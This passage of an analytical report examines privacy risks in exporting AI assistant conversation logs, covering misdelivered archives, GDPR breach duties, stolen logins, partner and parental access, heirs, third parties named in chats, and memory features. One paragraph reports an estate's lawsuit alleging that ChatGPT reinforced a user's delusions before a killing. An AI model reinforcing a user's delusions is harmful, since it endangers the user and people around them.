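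Cruder tests can also help. Amazon could have noticed that a customer with no Alexa device was about to receive 1,700 Alexa recordings. An AI company could withhold an archive that held far more conversations than the account, or conversations older than the account. These tests take little effort and work even when the company does not know what kind of mistake to expect.

Comparing account numbers fails if the company has stored a record under the wrong account. Suppose an employer reassigns a former employee's email address, j.smith@example.com, to a new J. Smith. If an AI company searches its support messages by email address, it could find both people's messages and send them all to whichever one makes a request. Every record would match the address, so the check would not reveal the mistake. The company would need to compare a second identifier, such as the account's creation date,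 and hold back any record it could not confidently match until someone had reviewed it.

None of the confirmed cases clearly had this cause, although it could explain the Skype reports. It is probably a bigger risk for formal access requests than for self-service exports. An export normally collects data from the signed-in account, whereas a response to an access request may also include emails, complaints and records from older systems that identify people in different ways.

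To catch mixed-up export jobs, the likely cause of the Takeout fault, developers need to check whose data is in the finished archive. Checking whose data the software requested is not enough, because in both the Takeout and ChatGPT faults it may have requested the right person's data and received someone else's. Developers can also create several artificial accounts, put a unique phrase in each, export them all at once, and check whether any account's phrase appears in another's archive. The test should include cancelled requests and heavy traffic, since the ChatGPT bug caused trouble mainly when cancellations increased.

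A correct archive can also go to the wrong address. Requiring the recipient to sign in, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT exports, is a good defence because someone who receives the link by mistake cannot use it. Providers that send archives as attachments or by post rely on having the right address, so they should check it against their records before sending.

Requiring a login does not protect a user's conversations if the provider puts them in someone else's archive. Schneider would have passed any login check, and so would the Takeout users who received strangers' videos. Encrypting the archive with a password chosen by the requester does not help either, because the wrong recipient knows the password.

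The provider should also keep a list of the items in each archive, using reference numbers so that the list does not become another copy of the conversations. With such a list, Google could have told Oberheide which videos had leaked. The provider should also record downloads, so that it can check whether anyone downloaded a misdelivered archive before it disabled the link. If nobody did, the mistake would have done little harm.

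Providers should also make it easy for recipients to report a mistake. An honest person who receives a stranger's archive may well want to help, whereas an impostor has every reason to keep quiet. Schneider tried to help, but Amazon did not answer him, and as a result its mistake became an international news story.

### Reporting a misdelivery

Sending a single archive to the wrong person can be a personal data breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental disclosure. Under Article 33, the provider has 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of the breach. There is an exception for breaches unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, although Dobush writes that the duty to notify applies to any breach. The provider must record every breach, including those it does not have to report.

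A provider that needs more time to investigate can send the regulator information in stages. It should describe the kind of data involved, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and what it has done about them. If it takes longer than 72 hours to notify the regulator, it has to explain why.

Article 34 separately requires the provider to tell the victims of a high-risk breach without undue delay, though it sets no deadline in hours. The provider need not tell them if it had made the data unreadable to the recipient, for instance through encryption, or has since taken steps that remove the high risk.

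A misdelivered conversation log would often meet the high-risk test, particularly if it revealed health problems or identified the user. The encryption exception would rarely apply if the recipient could open the archive. A recipient's promise to delete the file would reduce the risk, but the provider could not easily verify the deletion. Disabling the link, as Amazon did, removes the risk only if nobody has downloaded the archive.

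Amazon's duty to notify probably began when it received Schneider's email, or at the latest when someone there understood it. The company has not said when it contacted the authorities, so whether it met the deadline is unknown. It did not tell the speaker promptly. Heise reports that he learned of the leak from the journalists, although Amazon already knew.

Google said it informed the Irish commission immediately, but its users waited ten weeks to be told. Identifying whose videos had gone into which archives may have taken time, but Google could have sent a much earlier warning to everyone who had exported photos that week. Recipients might then have deleted the strangers' videos before watching them or copying them to a backup. Whether the delay broke the law depends partly on how serious the risk was, and Google did not publish its assessment of that risk.

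The Digital Omnibus, as the Commission first proposed it, would also relax the duty to notify regulators of breaches. Providers would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. Regulators might then never learn of a misdelivery involving a few harmless chats, which would make it harder to find out how often such mistakes happen.

OpenAI publicly explained the March 2023 fault and contacted the users whose payment information it may have exposed. Italy's data protection authority still accused the company of failing to notify it of the breach, which affected about 440 people in Italy. Informing users does not replace informing the regulator. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* explains that OpenAI had no lead regulator because it had no EU establishment on the day of the fault, so each country's authority could act on its own.

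In November 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for this and several other alleged violations, including training its models without a proper legal basis and failing to verify users' ages. The Court of Rome annulled the order on 18 March 2026, holding that the Italian authority should have transferred the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had become OpenAI's lead regulator by the time of the fine.

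The court did not consider whether OpenAI should have reported the breach. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the allegations remain open and the Irish commission will presumably deal with them.

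## Exports from hijacked, shared and inherited accounts

No employee handles a self-service export, so an impostor can't fool one and no one can attach the wrong file. But there is also no one to notice a suspicious request, which leaves only the login to protect the user's entire history.

Someone with access to an account can read its conversations without an export, but slowly. Reading the average InVivoGPT donor's 461 conversations at one a minute would take nearly eight hours. Requesting an export takes less than a minute, and the intruder keeps the copy even if the user later changes the password.

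OpenAI received 1,633,986 access requests worldwide in 2024 and denied 534, or about one in 3,060, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It responded in less than 72 hours on average. The low denial rate is weak evidence about fraud, because a request from an intruder who had already logged in would count as completed.

### The ChatGPT export, step by step

ChatGPT's export has five steps, and each one stops a different kind of attacker.

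| Step | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Request from a signed-in account | A stranger who knows only a name and email address | Someone with a working password, a stolen session or an unlocked device |
| Wait of up to seven days | An intruder who loses access before the archive is ready | An intruder nobody has noticed |
| Link sent by email or text | Someone who controls only the ChatGPT account | Someone who can also read the user's messages |
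| Link expires after 24 hours | Someone who finds the message later | Someone watching for it |
| Download while signed in to the same account | Someone who has only the message | Someone who has both the message and the account |

A thief who has only the ChatGPT password should be unable to export the conversations, because the download link goes to the user's mailbox or phone, though the thief could still read them on screen. Someone with the user's unlocked phone may be able to complete the export, since the phone often has the ChatGPT app, email and text messages on it. That person would need the phone twice, once to request the archive and again within 24 hours of the link arriving.

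The wait for an export gives a user who notices the intrusion time to change the password. Doing so ends all current sessions within 30 minutes, according to OpenAI, so an intruder who didn't know the new password could no longer download the archive. The steps OpenAI lists for requesting an export do not include re-entering the password.

People who cannot sign in can use the Privacy Portal. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, users deleting an account there must verify the account's email address or a linked phone number, and anyone who can't verify either must request a manual review. The portal probably applies a similar check to downloads. If so, someone who controlled the account's mailbox could get the archive without the password, though they could usually reset the password anyway.

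Google Takeout, which delivers Gemini chats, has a stricter login check. Google asks for the password again if the user has not entered it recently, and it may ask for a second step on accounts with two-step verification. It may also delay or block actions that seem risky. These checks should stop many intruders who have a stolen session but no password.

Takeout gives an intruder more opportunities in other ways. Its download link lasts about seven days and works five times. A user can also send the archive to Dropbox, OneDrive or Box, and schedule a new one every two months for a year. An intruder might be able to link their own storage account and collect the archives there without opening the victim's mailbox. Google's instructions do not mention checking who owns the storage account, but Google emails the user when an archive is ready.

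According to Anthropic, users cannot export their Claude data from the phone apps, and the download link may work only once. If an intruder used the link first, the user's own attempt might fail, which would at least be a clue to the intrusion.

### The Spotify and Twitter cases

Intruders have used export tools in at least two public cases, neither of which involved an AI assistant. In September 2018, Jean Yang, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that someone had broken into her Spotify account and requested her data. The New Statesman (2018) reported that the intruder downloaded her streaming history, date of birth and card details. Yang's post, which the magazine quoted, mentioned only her listening history, so the card details are less certain.

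Yang lived in the United States, but Spotify had introduced its GDPR export worldwide. Spotify did not offer two-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity besides the password. Yang suggested requiring such a check before anyone could download an account's data.

Techdirt's *Unintended Consequences* (2018) blamed the GDPR for creating a new way to steal private data. Some readers objected that the real problem was the break-in, and that Google had offered Takeout long before the law. The GDPR did not let the intruder in, but the export made Yang's password more valuable to a thief. An export does the same for the password to any assistant that keeps years of conversations.

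As early as 1978, the Lindop Committee, which advised the British government on data protection, warned that a right of access would probably cause more records to reach unauthorised people, according to the New Statesman.

On 15 July 2020, attackers tricked Twitter employees over the phone and gained access to the company's internal support tools. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the direct messages of 36 and downloaded the archives of seven, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). The company had first said that up to eight archives were downloaded, none from verified accounts. The archives included direct messages, according to a Twitter statement quoted by Security Affairs.

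A stronger password would not have protected these users, because the attackers reset passwords with Twitter's own tools. The exports didn't need an employee's approval, but employees could give someone access to an account. An AI company has the same weakness if its support staff can reset logins. After the attack, Twitter temporarily restricted its download tool, which protected users' archives but also kept users from getting their own data.

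### Stolen logins for AI assistants

Criminals already steal logins for AI assistants in large numbers, mostly with infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other login data from infected computers. Infostealers exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025, according to IBM (2026). When a seller using the name emirking offered OpenAI logins, the security company KELA traced a sample to infostealer data, which suggests that the logins were stolen from users' computers and not from OpenAI.

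The wider trade in stolen logins is much bigger. A single infostealer, StealC, took almost 9.9 million unique logins for all kinds of websites between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*.

After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. A thief who copies a valid token can often get into the account without entering a password or passing the two-factor check.

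Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed a batch of stolen data that criminals released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and included 561 tokens for Anthropic, 164 of them unexpired, and 38 for the companion chatbot service Character.ai, 31 unexpired. It also included 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

About 71 per cent of the computers had Google tokens. These also put ChatGPT data at risk, because a thief who gets into both a user's Gmail and their ChatGPT account could collect the export link. Okta sells protection against this kind of theft, and an unexpired token may no longer open an account. Even so, the batch was a free sample that criminals use to advertise larger collections.

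None of these reports describes an intruder requesting an export, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of a hijacker downloading an AI assistant's archive. Thieves often want something other than the archive, such as the use of AI models at the victim's expense. Okta describes criminals who run models through other people's accounts, which cost one organisation nearly $1 million. But Ryan Anschutz of IBM told IT Brew (2026) that an intruder could quietly watch a victim's prompts to learn what the victim was developing.

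The lack of known cases is weak evidence that exports are safe, since victims would have trouble noticing that someone had exported their data. An intruder with access to the victim's mailbox could delete the message containing the export link. ChatGPT users can see which devices are signed in, but not sessions that have recently ended, according to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*. The guide mentions no record of past exports.

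### Partners

People close to the user have advantages that remote criminals lack. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) assumes that an abusive partner can usually get hold of the victim's phone and unlock it, either by guessing the passcode or by using their own registered fingerprint or face. It also assumes that the partner has little technical skill, but requesting an export and searching the archive in its viewer require none.

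A partner who cannot guess a password may be able to demand it. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) points out that partners may have leverage because they control the victim's money or know the victim's immigration status. A data protection officer reported that a former spouse had tried to use an access request during a divorce. That spouse might have found it easier to use a phone that was still signed in.

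*The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that people look for ways to spy on their partners. It covers five public forums with more than 200,000 posts. Two consisted mostly of spam advertising spyware, so the researchers read a sample of 250 threads from each of the other three. Surveillance of a partner came up in 78, 51 and 18 per cent of the sampled threads.

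In roughly a third of those threads, the discussion escalated towards surveillance. Forum users recommended hidden recorders, tools that recover data from phone backups, private investigators, and ways to trick or pressure a partner into unlocking a device. The posts predate ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether people now use chatbot exports this way. But an export, like a phone backup, gives a suspicious partner a large private record to search later.

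An assistant's log may be particularly dangerous in an abusive relationship. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) says that survivors of abuse now discuss their situations with chatbots. In its invented example, a woman whose partner demands to know her location at all times asks an assistant to write an apology for refusing. A real log might also contain questions about shelters, lawyers or how to leave safely. An abuser who found them could learn of a plan to leave before the victim acted on it.

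### Parents

Parents may have good reasons to look at a child's data. Alashwali (2026), in *Users' Activity Logs*, reanalysed interviews with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia and found that participants valued activity logs for checking what their children had viewed. Alashwali warns that the same logs could help a violent partner stalk someone, although this is the researcher's inference rather than something participants reported.

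Under the GDPR, the right of access belongs to the child, even when a parent exercises it. The European Data Protection Board says the child's best interests should guide such requests. A parent asking for a six-year-old's voice recordings is in a different position from one asking for a sixteen-year-old's conversations about sexuality. An export tool cannot distinguish between these requests, and if the parent uses the child's login, the request looks like the child's own.

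In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's and change certain settings. To respect the teenager's privacy, OpenAI did not let parents read the conversations, though it could alert them if it detected signs of serious danger. A parent who picked up the teenager's unlocked phone and exported the log could read the conversations anyway.

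### Heirs and the logs of dead users

The GDPR does not protect the personal data of dead people, although Recital 27 lets each country make its own rules. Denmark's data protection law applies for ten years after a person's death. France lets people leave instructions about their data. If they leave none, their heirs have limited rights, such as obtaining what they need to settle the estate. Italy lets relatives exercise some of the dead person's data rights for family reasons that deserve protection.

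In Germany, heirs can rely on inheritance law instead. The parents of a 15-year-old girl who died under a train in Berlin wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had killed herself. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that they had inherited her contract with Facebook and could see the account. Facebook gave them a USB stick with a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. In 2020, the court held that this was not enough and that the parents must be able to look around the account as their daughter could have.

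The same reasoning could apply to a German user's ChatGPT account. If it does, an archive might satisfy an access request from a living user but not a claim from a dead user's heirs.

Many US states follow a model law under which an executor can usually get the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person consented. It is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under the law.

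In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Soelberg had posted some of the conversations online, but according to the complaint, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full chat history.

Adams was not the user, so her estate could not have relied on a right to inherit the account. Its best option was to ask the court to order disclosure of the log as evidence. The complete log could help establish whether ChatGPT encouraged the killing, but it could also contain unrelated confessions and details about living people. A court can limit who reads such material, but an export does not restrict what the recipient does with it.

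Families who can unlock a dead relative's device may not need to go to court to read that person's AI conversations. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and later sued OpenAI. Access may therefore depend more on knowing the passcode than on the law. Users cannot count on the provider to know whether they wanted relatives to read their conversations.

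### What better safeguards would cost

The simplest improvement would be to require a fresh login before every export. Alashwali recommends requiring an extra verification step for activity logs. Google offers one, but leaves it off by default and hides it inside the activity pages. Entering a password takes a few seconds and would stop a thief who had only a session token. It would do less against a partner who knew the password or could unlock the phone where it was saved.

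OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, shortens sessions and sends an email about each login. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device, which the user normally unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The setting also disables account recovery by email, so access to the user's mailbox is no longer enough to take over the account.

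A user who loses every passkey and recovery key may lose the account permanently, and even a user with a valid recovery key must wait 48 hours. These rules may suit a journalist whom hackers are targeting, but they would be a harsh default for hundreds of millions of people. They also may not stop a partner whose fingerprint unlocks the phone that holds the passkey.

A fixed waiting period before exports would give victims time to react. Google already delays archives by two days for members of its Advanced Protection Program, a stricter security setting for people at high risk. A two-day delay would fit easily within the GDPR's one-month deadline, and most users could tolerate it. But the delay could hurt an abuse survivor who needed to save evidence before a partner deleted it.

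A provider could instead delay only suspicious exports. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert* lists unfamiliar locations or devices, sudden changes in use and unusually many simultaneous logins as triggers for the company's existing alerts. These signs could identify a criminal abroad but would probably miss a partner using the victim's own phone at home.

Delaying an export helps only if the user learns about the request and responds. In Markert, Lassak and colleagues' *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), 229 people created accounts for what they thought was a psychological test. Some then received a notice about a login they had not made. Only 22 per cent of those who should have changed their password did so.

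People might react more strongly to a message about years of private conversations than to one about a study account. Export notices would also be rarer than login notices, so users would be less likely to tire of them. But the low response in the study is another reason to require users to confirm exports, preferably through a different channel from the one that delivers the download link, instead of only notifying them.

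Sending export notices by email, by text and in the app would make it harder for a remote thief to hide them all. It would not help if a partner held the phone that received all three, and it could endanger a survivor who was secretly exporting their own log. So users should be able to choose a trusted address for notices in advance, but changing it should require a fresh login and a delay. Otherwise an intruder could redirect the notices.

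The provider could also list past exports in the account settings, with the date and device of each request and download. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) recommends letting users review logins and important account changes, and warns that too many false alarms can mislead them. An export list would not create any alarms, and users could ignore it. It would not prevent a theft, but a victim who found an unfamiliar download could warn the people mentioned in the log, change a plan to leave, or report the intrusion with the date as evidence.

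## Other people's data inside a user's conversations

Suppose Maria asks an AI assistant how to support her friend Tom Becker, who has just learned that he has multiple sclerosis and has not told his wife. The conversation is Maria's personal data, because it records her question and her worries, and it is also Tom's, because it reveals his illness. Either of them can ask the provider for it. Tom's diagnosis would be in the archive Maria receives, and Tom may find out what Maria told the assistant if he makes a request himself.

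People often consult assistants about someone else's health. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* sorted 15,555 health conversations by whose health they concerned. Depending on the country, only 46 to 64 per cent were clearly about the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11 per cent of women's conversations about health concerned a dependent, compared with 1 per cent of men's. In India, the figure was 3 per cent for both women and men. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which one in seven concerned someone the user cared for.

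Users also paste in other people's words. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who gave a chatbot other people's WhatsApp messages for help drafting an article. The paper uses the term "interdependent privacy" for situations where one person's privacy depends on what someone else chooses to share.

### The limit in Article 15(4)

Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, giving a person a copy of their data must not harm other people's rights and freedoms, including data protection, confidential correspondence and trade secrets. *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* divide the assessment into three steps. First, the provider establishes that releasing this particular copy would harm someone's rights, since a general worry is not enough. Second, it weighs everyone's interests, considering how likely and severe the harm would be, and tries to reconcile them,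 for instance by blacking out names. Third, if the interests can't be reconciled, it decides whose rights prevail.

The guidelines apply these steps to a customer who asks a retailer for the recording of their call. The recording contains an employee's voice, but the retailer can release all of it because the employee is hard to identify and the conversation is professional. A diagnosis that a man has kept from his wife would weigh much more heavily against release.

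The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a short summary of the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, warns organisations not to use other people's rights as a reason to withhold everything. A pastoral centre in Ireland withheld an entire record requested by a former employee because it also concerned one of the centre's counselling clients. In its *Case Studies 2025* (2026), the Data Protection Commission accepts that the centre had weighed the interests thoroughly, but says it found a complete refusal disproportionate. The centre then supplied a redacted version.

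*Exemptions*, guidance from the UK regulator (the ICO), sets out similar steps. An organisation first considers whether it can remove the other person's information. If it can't, it considers whether that person has consented, and if not, whether disclosure would be reasonable anyway. It doesn't have to ask for consent, and sometimes it shouldn't. For example, if an AI company asked Tom whether Maria could have a copy of her conversation, he would learn that she had discussed him.

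### When users get their own words back

Maria already knows what she typed about Tom, so redacting it from her archive would not keep it from her. The ICO considers disclosure more likely to be reasonable when the requester already has the information. A conversation about supporting Tom would also make little sense with his details removed. To redact them, the provider would have to search every conversation for other people's data, which would mean processing Tom's diagnosis again. Returning users' own words without redaction is therefore a sensible default.

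That reasoning doesn't cover everything in an archive. The assistant may have looked Tom up online and added facts that Maria never read. If her partner also uses the account, the archive may contain conversations she knows nothing about.

Some users also typed in data that they no longer have a right to hold. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, gives a fictional example in which medical staff enter a patient's blood pressure, heart rate and family history to produce a clinical report. If a nurse did this in a personal account, the nurse could still export the patient's details after leaving the hospital. The Data Protection Commission's data breach cases include one in which an employee uploaded CVs to an AI tool. A provider will rarely be able to tell such material from data that users are entitled to keep.

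Words that someone else typed can count as the requester's personal data. *Guidelines 01/2022* describe a fraudster who plays online poker using a victim's name and credit card. The casino must give the victim the data it collected, including data about the games the fraudster played. By analogy, if a fraudster opened an AI assistant account in someone's name, that person could probably ask for the conversations.

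If Maria's archive goes to an impostor, the leak harms Tom as well. If the provider must notify the victims of a high-risk breach, it must notify him too, but it may not know who he is or how to reach him. The GDPR allows a public announcement instead when contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. Tom would have little reason to think an announcement about leaked chatbot accounts concerned him, particularly if he had never used the chatbot.

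### When the friend makes the request

Tom can use the right of access against the company that stores Maria's conversation, but not against Maria, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities.

The company would first have to find the passage. *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* say that a search must extend to records about other people if they are likely to contain the requester's data. But an AI company organises conversations by account, and Tom may not have one. Searching all conversations for "Tom Becker" would miss those where the user wrote only "Tom" or "my friend from work", and would find other people with the same name. If the search returned 400 conversations and five were about the right man, someone would have to look through 395 irrelevant ones to find them. The guidelines acknowledge that search functions built to answer access requests can put privacy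 at risk.

EU and UK law differ on how much effort the company must make to answer a request. Under the EU guidelines, there is no general exception for requests that take a great deal of effort. In the UK, an organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search, as the ICO repeats in its guidance on AI-written requests. A British provider could therefore more easily argue that reading hundreds of strangers' conversations is disproportionate.

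A company might instead rely on Article 11 and argue that it cannot tell which conversations are about Tom. In an example from the guidelines, a person requesting security camera footage gives the day and time, which may allow the operator to find it. Tom could say that Maria had probably discussed him in early May. This would make the search much easier, but the company would be opening one customer's private conversations because someone else suspected that they mentioned him.

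Whether Article 11 applies is also debatable. In another of the guidelines' examples, an advertising company recognises a person's browser well enough to show targeted adverts, so it cannot claim to be unable to identify that person. An AI company that could already search its users' conversations for a name, perhaps to investigate misuse, would have similar trouble claiming that it could not find Tom. It would still need to confirm that he was the Tom Becker mentioned in them, which his passport would not prove.

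If the company found the passage, releasing it could expose Maria. Tom may have told only two people about his diagnosis, so removing her name would hardly protect her. The ICO describes the same problem with a complaint about a noisy neighbour, whom the complainant can identify even without a name. If confirming that the information exists would itself cause harm, the ICO allows an organisation to neither confirm nor deny having it.

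The risk is much more serious if the requester is violent. An abusive husband could ask an AI company for everything its users had said about him, and his wife's questions about her injuries and the nearest shelter would contain his personal data. He would pass an identity check, because he would be using his own name and a genuine passport. The company would have to recognise the danger from what his wife had written and withhold the conversation under Article 15(4).

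Withholding the conversation might not protect the wife, because Article 15 also entitles people to "any available information" about where their data came from. Under the Board's guidelines, Article 15(4) does not apply to this additional information. Taken literally, the guidelines would let the company withhold the wife's messages from her husband but require it to name her as the source. A court would probably avoid that result. In the Finnish bank case, the Court of Justice weighed employees' rights before deciding whether a customer could learn their names.

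The UK exemption does cover additional information. The ICO's example is an employee accused of harassment who asks who has received his data. The employer can say its legal department received it, without naming the lawyers. An AI company could likewise say the information came from another user, without naming that user.

There appears to be no published case of an AI company giving someone passages from other users' conversations. The usual request forms do not suit people like Tom, since OpenAI's and Amazon's assume the requester has an account. The closest published answer concerns training data, which OpenAI said it could search for a verified email address but not for every passage about a person. Searching conversation logs the same way would probably miss Tom, because people rarely type a friend's email address when asking for advice.

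Refusing these requests by default leaves Tom unable to check or correct what the company holds about him. But Maria could no longer confide in an assistant if anyone she mentioned could obtain her words, and such disclosures would endanger some users. A company should probably release these passages only when it can show that doing so would not expose the user.

Software could do some of the sorting and redaction. Hussain and colleagues tested eight openly available language models on 97 invented situations involving shared data, such as group chats and calendars. Six models correctly classified the data as belonging to several people more than 90 per cent of the time, but seven scored below 74 per cent at identifying the other people affected. The correct answer on the first task was always "yes", so a model could have scored well without being able to tell shared data from personal data.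 The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so current systems would probably do better. Even finding every name would not reveal which details Tom could use to recognise Maria.

### Colleagues' requests for workplace logs

A request like Tom's is much easier to answer at work. The employer usually decides how a workplace assistant processes data, so the employer must answer the request, and it knows its employees' names. It may also have the tools to search. Microsoft stores Microsoft 365 Copilot's prompts and replies in the user's work mailbox, where authorised administrators can search them with its Purview eDiscovery software. OpenAI offers Enterprise customers a compliance interface for retrieving conversations.

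Suppose a manager asks the company's AI assistant to turn notes on the "poor attitude" of an employee, Daniel, into a formal warning, and Daniel later makes an access request. *Guidelines 01/2022* treat performance reviews and disciplinary records as the employee's personal data, and there is no obvious reason to treat the manager's prompt differently. The assistant's draft is also about Daniel, even if the manager never sent it.

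The manager could not easily keep the prompt secret by calling it confidential. An Irish Education and Training Board tried to withhold a manager's opinion this way when a former employee asked for documents about themselves. Irish law can protect opinions given in confidence, but the Data Protection Commission found that that manager had given the opinion as part of assessing the employee's work. The Commission recommended releasing it because managers should normally be prepared to defend such opinions. It accepted the redactions that protected other people.

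An ordinary colleague may get more protection. In March 2022, the Düsseldorf Administrative Court refused an employee access to the transcript of an appraisal in which a colleague had criticised them, according to Mondaq's *Düsseldorf Administrative Court on the right to access under article 15*. The Mondaq article concludes that people cannot request transcripts that contain only what others said about them. That seems too broad, because the EU's highest court has held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, and a colleague's criticism is hard to distinguish from them. The colleague's rights are a better reason to withhold the transcript.

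The same distinction could apply to prompts. If one of Daniel's colleagues had asked the assistant how to cope with his bullying, the employer would have good reason to withhold the conversation. In a team of four, redacting the colleague's name would do little to hide who wrote it. But if a manager's prompt mentioned Daniel alongside three other employees, the employer could redact the others' data and release the rest. The Irish regulator approved of an employer that had redacted documents so that only the requester's data remained visible.

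Employers should also record why they withheld something. When a former employee complained about an Irish school's redactions, the regulator asked how the school had balanced the competing rights, and it compared the redacted records with the originals.

Employers may still struggle to decide how much of a conversation to release. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' associations, asked the European Data Protection Board for practical examples of how to respect other people's rights and when to provide a whole document instead of only the personal data in it. Daniel would probably need both the manager's prompt and the assistant's draft, since the draft alone would not show which criticisms came from the manager and which the assistant had added.

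None of this helps Daniel if the manager used a personal ChatGPT account. The employer might be responsible for what the manager did with Daniel's data, but it could not search the account. OpenAI could search it, but would have to treat Daniel as it would treat Tom.

### Guests and households

A smart speaker can record people who never chose to use it. The Alexa recordings that Amazon sent to a stranger in 2018 revealed both the user and the user's companion. In its guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board recognises that these devices may process the data of visitors and people they record by accident.

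A dinner guest who wanted such a recording would face the same problem as Tom, because Amazon stores it under the host's account, which the guest cannot sign in to. The guest could give the date and time, as with security camera footage, but Amazon might then need a sample of the guest's voice to check the claim, which would mean collecting more sensitive data to release a few seconds of sound.

The host, by contrast, can usually play the recording in the Alexa app or get it in an archive. This reveals little if the host was in the room, but the smart speaker may also have recorded a babysitter's phone call or a flatmate's argument while the host was out. Article 15(4) would then give Amazon a reason to withhold the recording, although Amazon would have no simple way to detect automatically who was at home.

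California has largely removed the danger that Tonsager saw in how its privacy law treated household data. Amendments that voters approved in 2020 have, since 2023, exempted this data from the law's rights of access, correction and deletion. The law defines a household as people who live at the same address and share devices or services, so a dinner guest would not be part of it.

The exemption makes it harder for one flatmate to obtain another's data by asking for the household's records. It also lets a company refuse to give anyone a record that it can link only to the household. If the company can link a recording to a particular resident, for instance through a voice profile, that resident's right of access should still apply.

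### Consent in donated archives

Researchers who collect message archives also receive data about people who never joined the study. *Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (2024) reports a survey on how researchers should treat the other members of a donated chat. Of the respondents, 96.1 per cent agreed that researchers should get every member's consent before collecting any data, even if only one member took part directly. Only 1.5 per cent disagreed. Most still wanted everyone's consent even if the researchers anonymised the data so that nobody could link it to a member.

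The respondents disagreed more about whether they trusted their contacts to share chat data with researchers appropriately. One respondent thought it odd that the other members would not receive the forms that researchers usually give participants.

An assistant's log is different because the user is normally the only human in the conversation. Tom wrote none of Maria's messages, so the survey does not directly show whether people in his position would expect a veto. They might well feel more strongly about it, since a WhatsApp user at least knows the chat exists. But asking Tom for consent would reveal that Maria had discussed his illness. A strict consent rule could harm the friendship without making the data safer, and would probably make research on real conversations impossible.

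Researchers have mostly relied on other protections. Karnam and colleagues told their donors about the risks, stored the archives on secure servers and did not share them with third parties. They plan to delete the data within three years of finishing the project. In the study of health advice, a script removed names and other personal details before the upload. These measures reduce the risk to people like Tom, but a script that deletes "Tom Becker" may leave "my friend at the Cork office who has just been diagnosed with MS and hasn't told his wife", from which his colleagues would recognise him.

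## What assistant memory adds to the archive

Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. If Maria mentions that her friend Tom has multiple sclerosis, her assistant might save that as a one-line note, stored separately from the conversation. Anyone who obtained the note would learn of Tom's illness without searching hundreds of chats, and the note might remain after Maria deleted the conversation.

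### How memory works in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

An assistant can save individual facts, compile a summary from past chats, or search old chats when a new question seems related. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine these methods in different ways, and OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their designs in 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024 and at first saved individual facts. It wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and compiles what seems useful. The version it began releasing in June 2026 builds on that process and also revises old information, so a note about a trip to Singapore in July changes to the past tense once the trip is over.

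According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on chats and, depending on the user's plan and region, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a memory summary, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories.

Claude used to write a single summary of a user's chats and refresh it every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic moved most users to short files sorted by topic, which Claude updates during conversations. Users can read, edit or delete each file, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats and retrieve details from them.

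By default, Claude does not save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics to memory. Users can allow this, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves such information. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks.

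Gemini users can type facts into a settings page or tell the assistant to remember them, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Gemini also learns from past chats. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported that this feature is on by default and stores details such as the user's name, job, hobbies and location. Another feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini use information from connected Google apps, but Google excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the beta.

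### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

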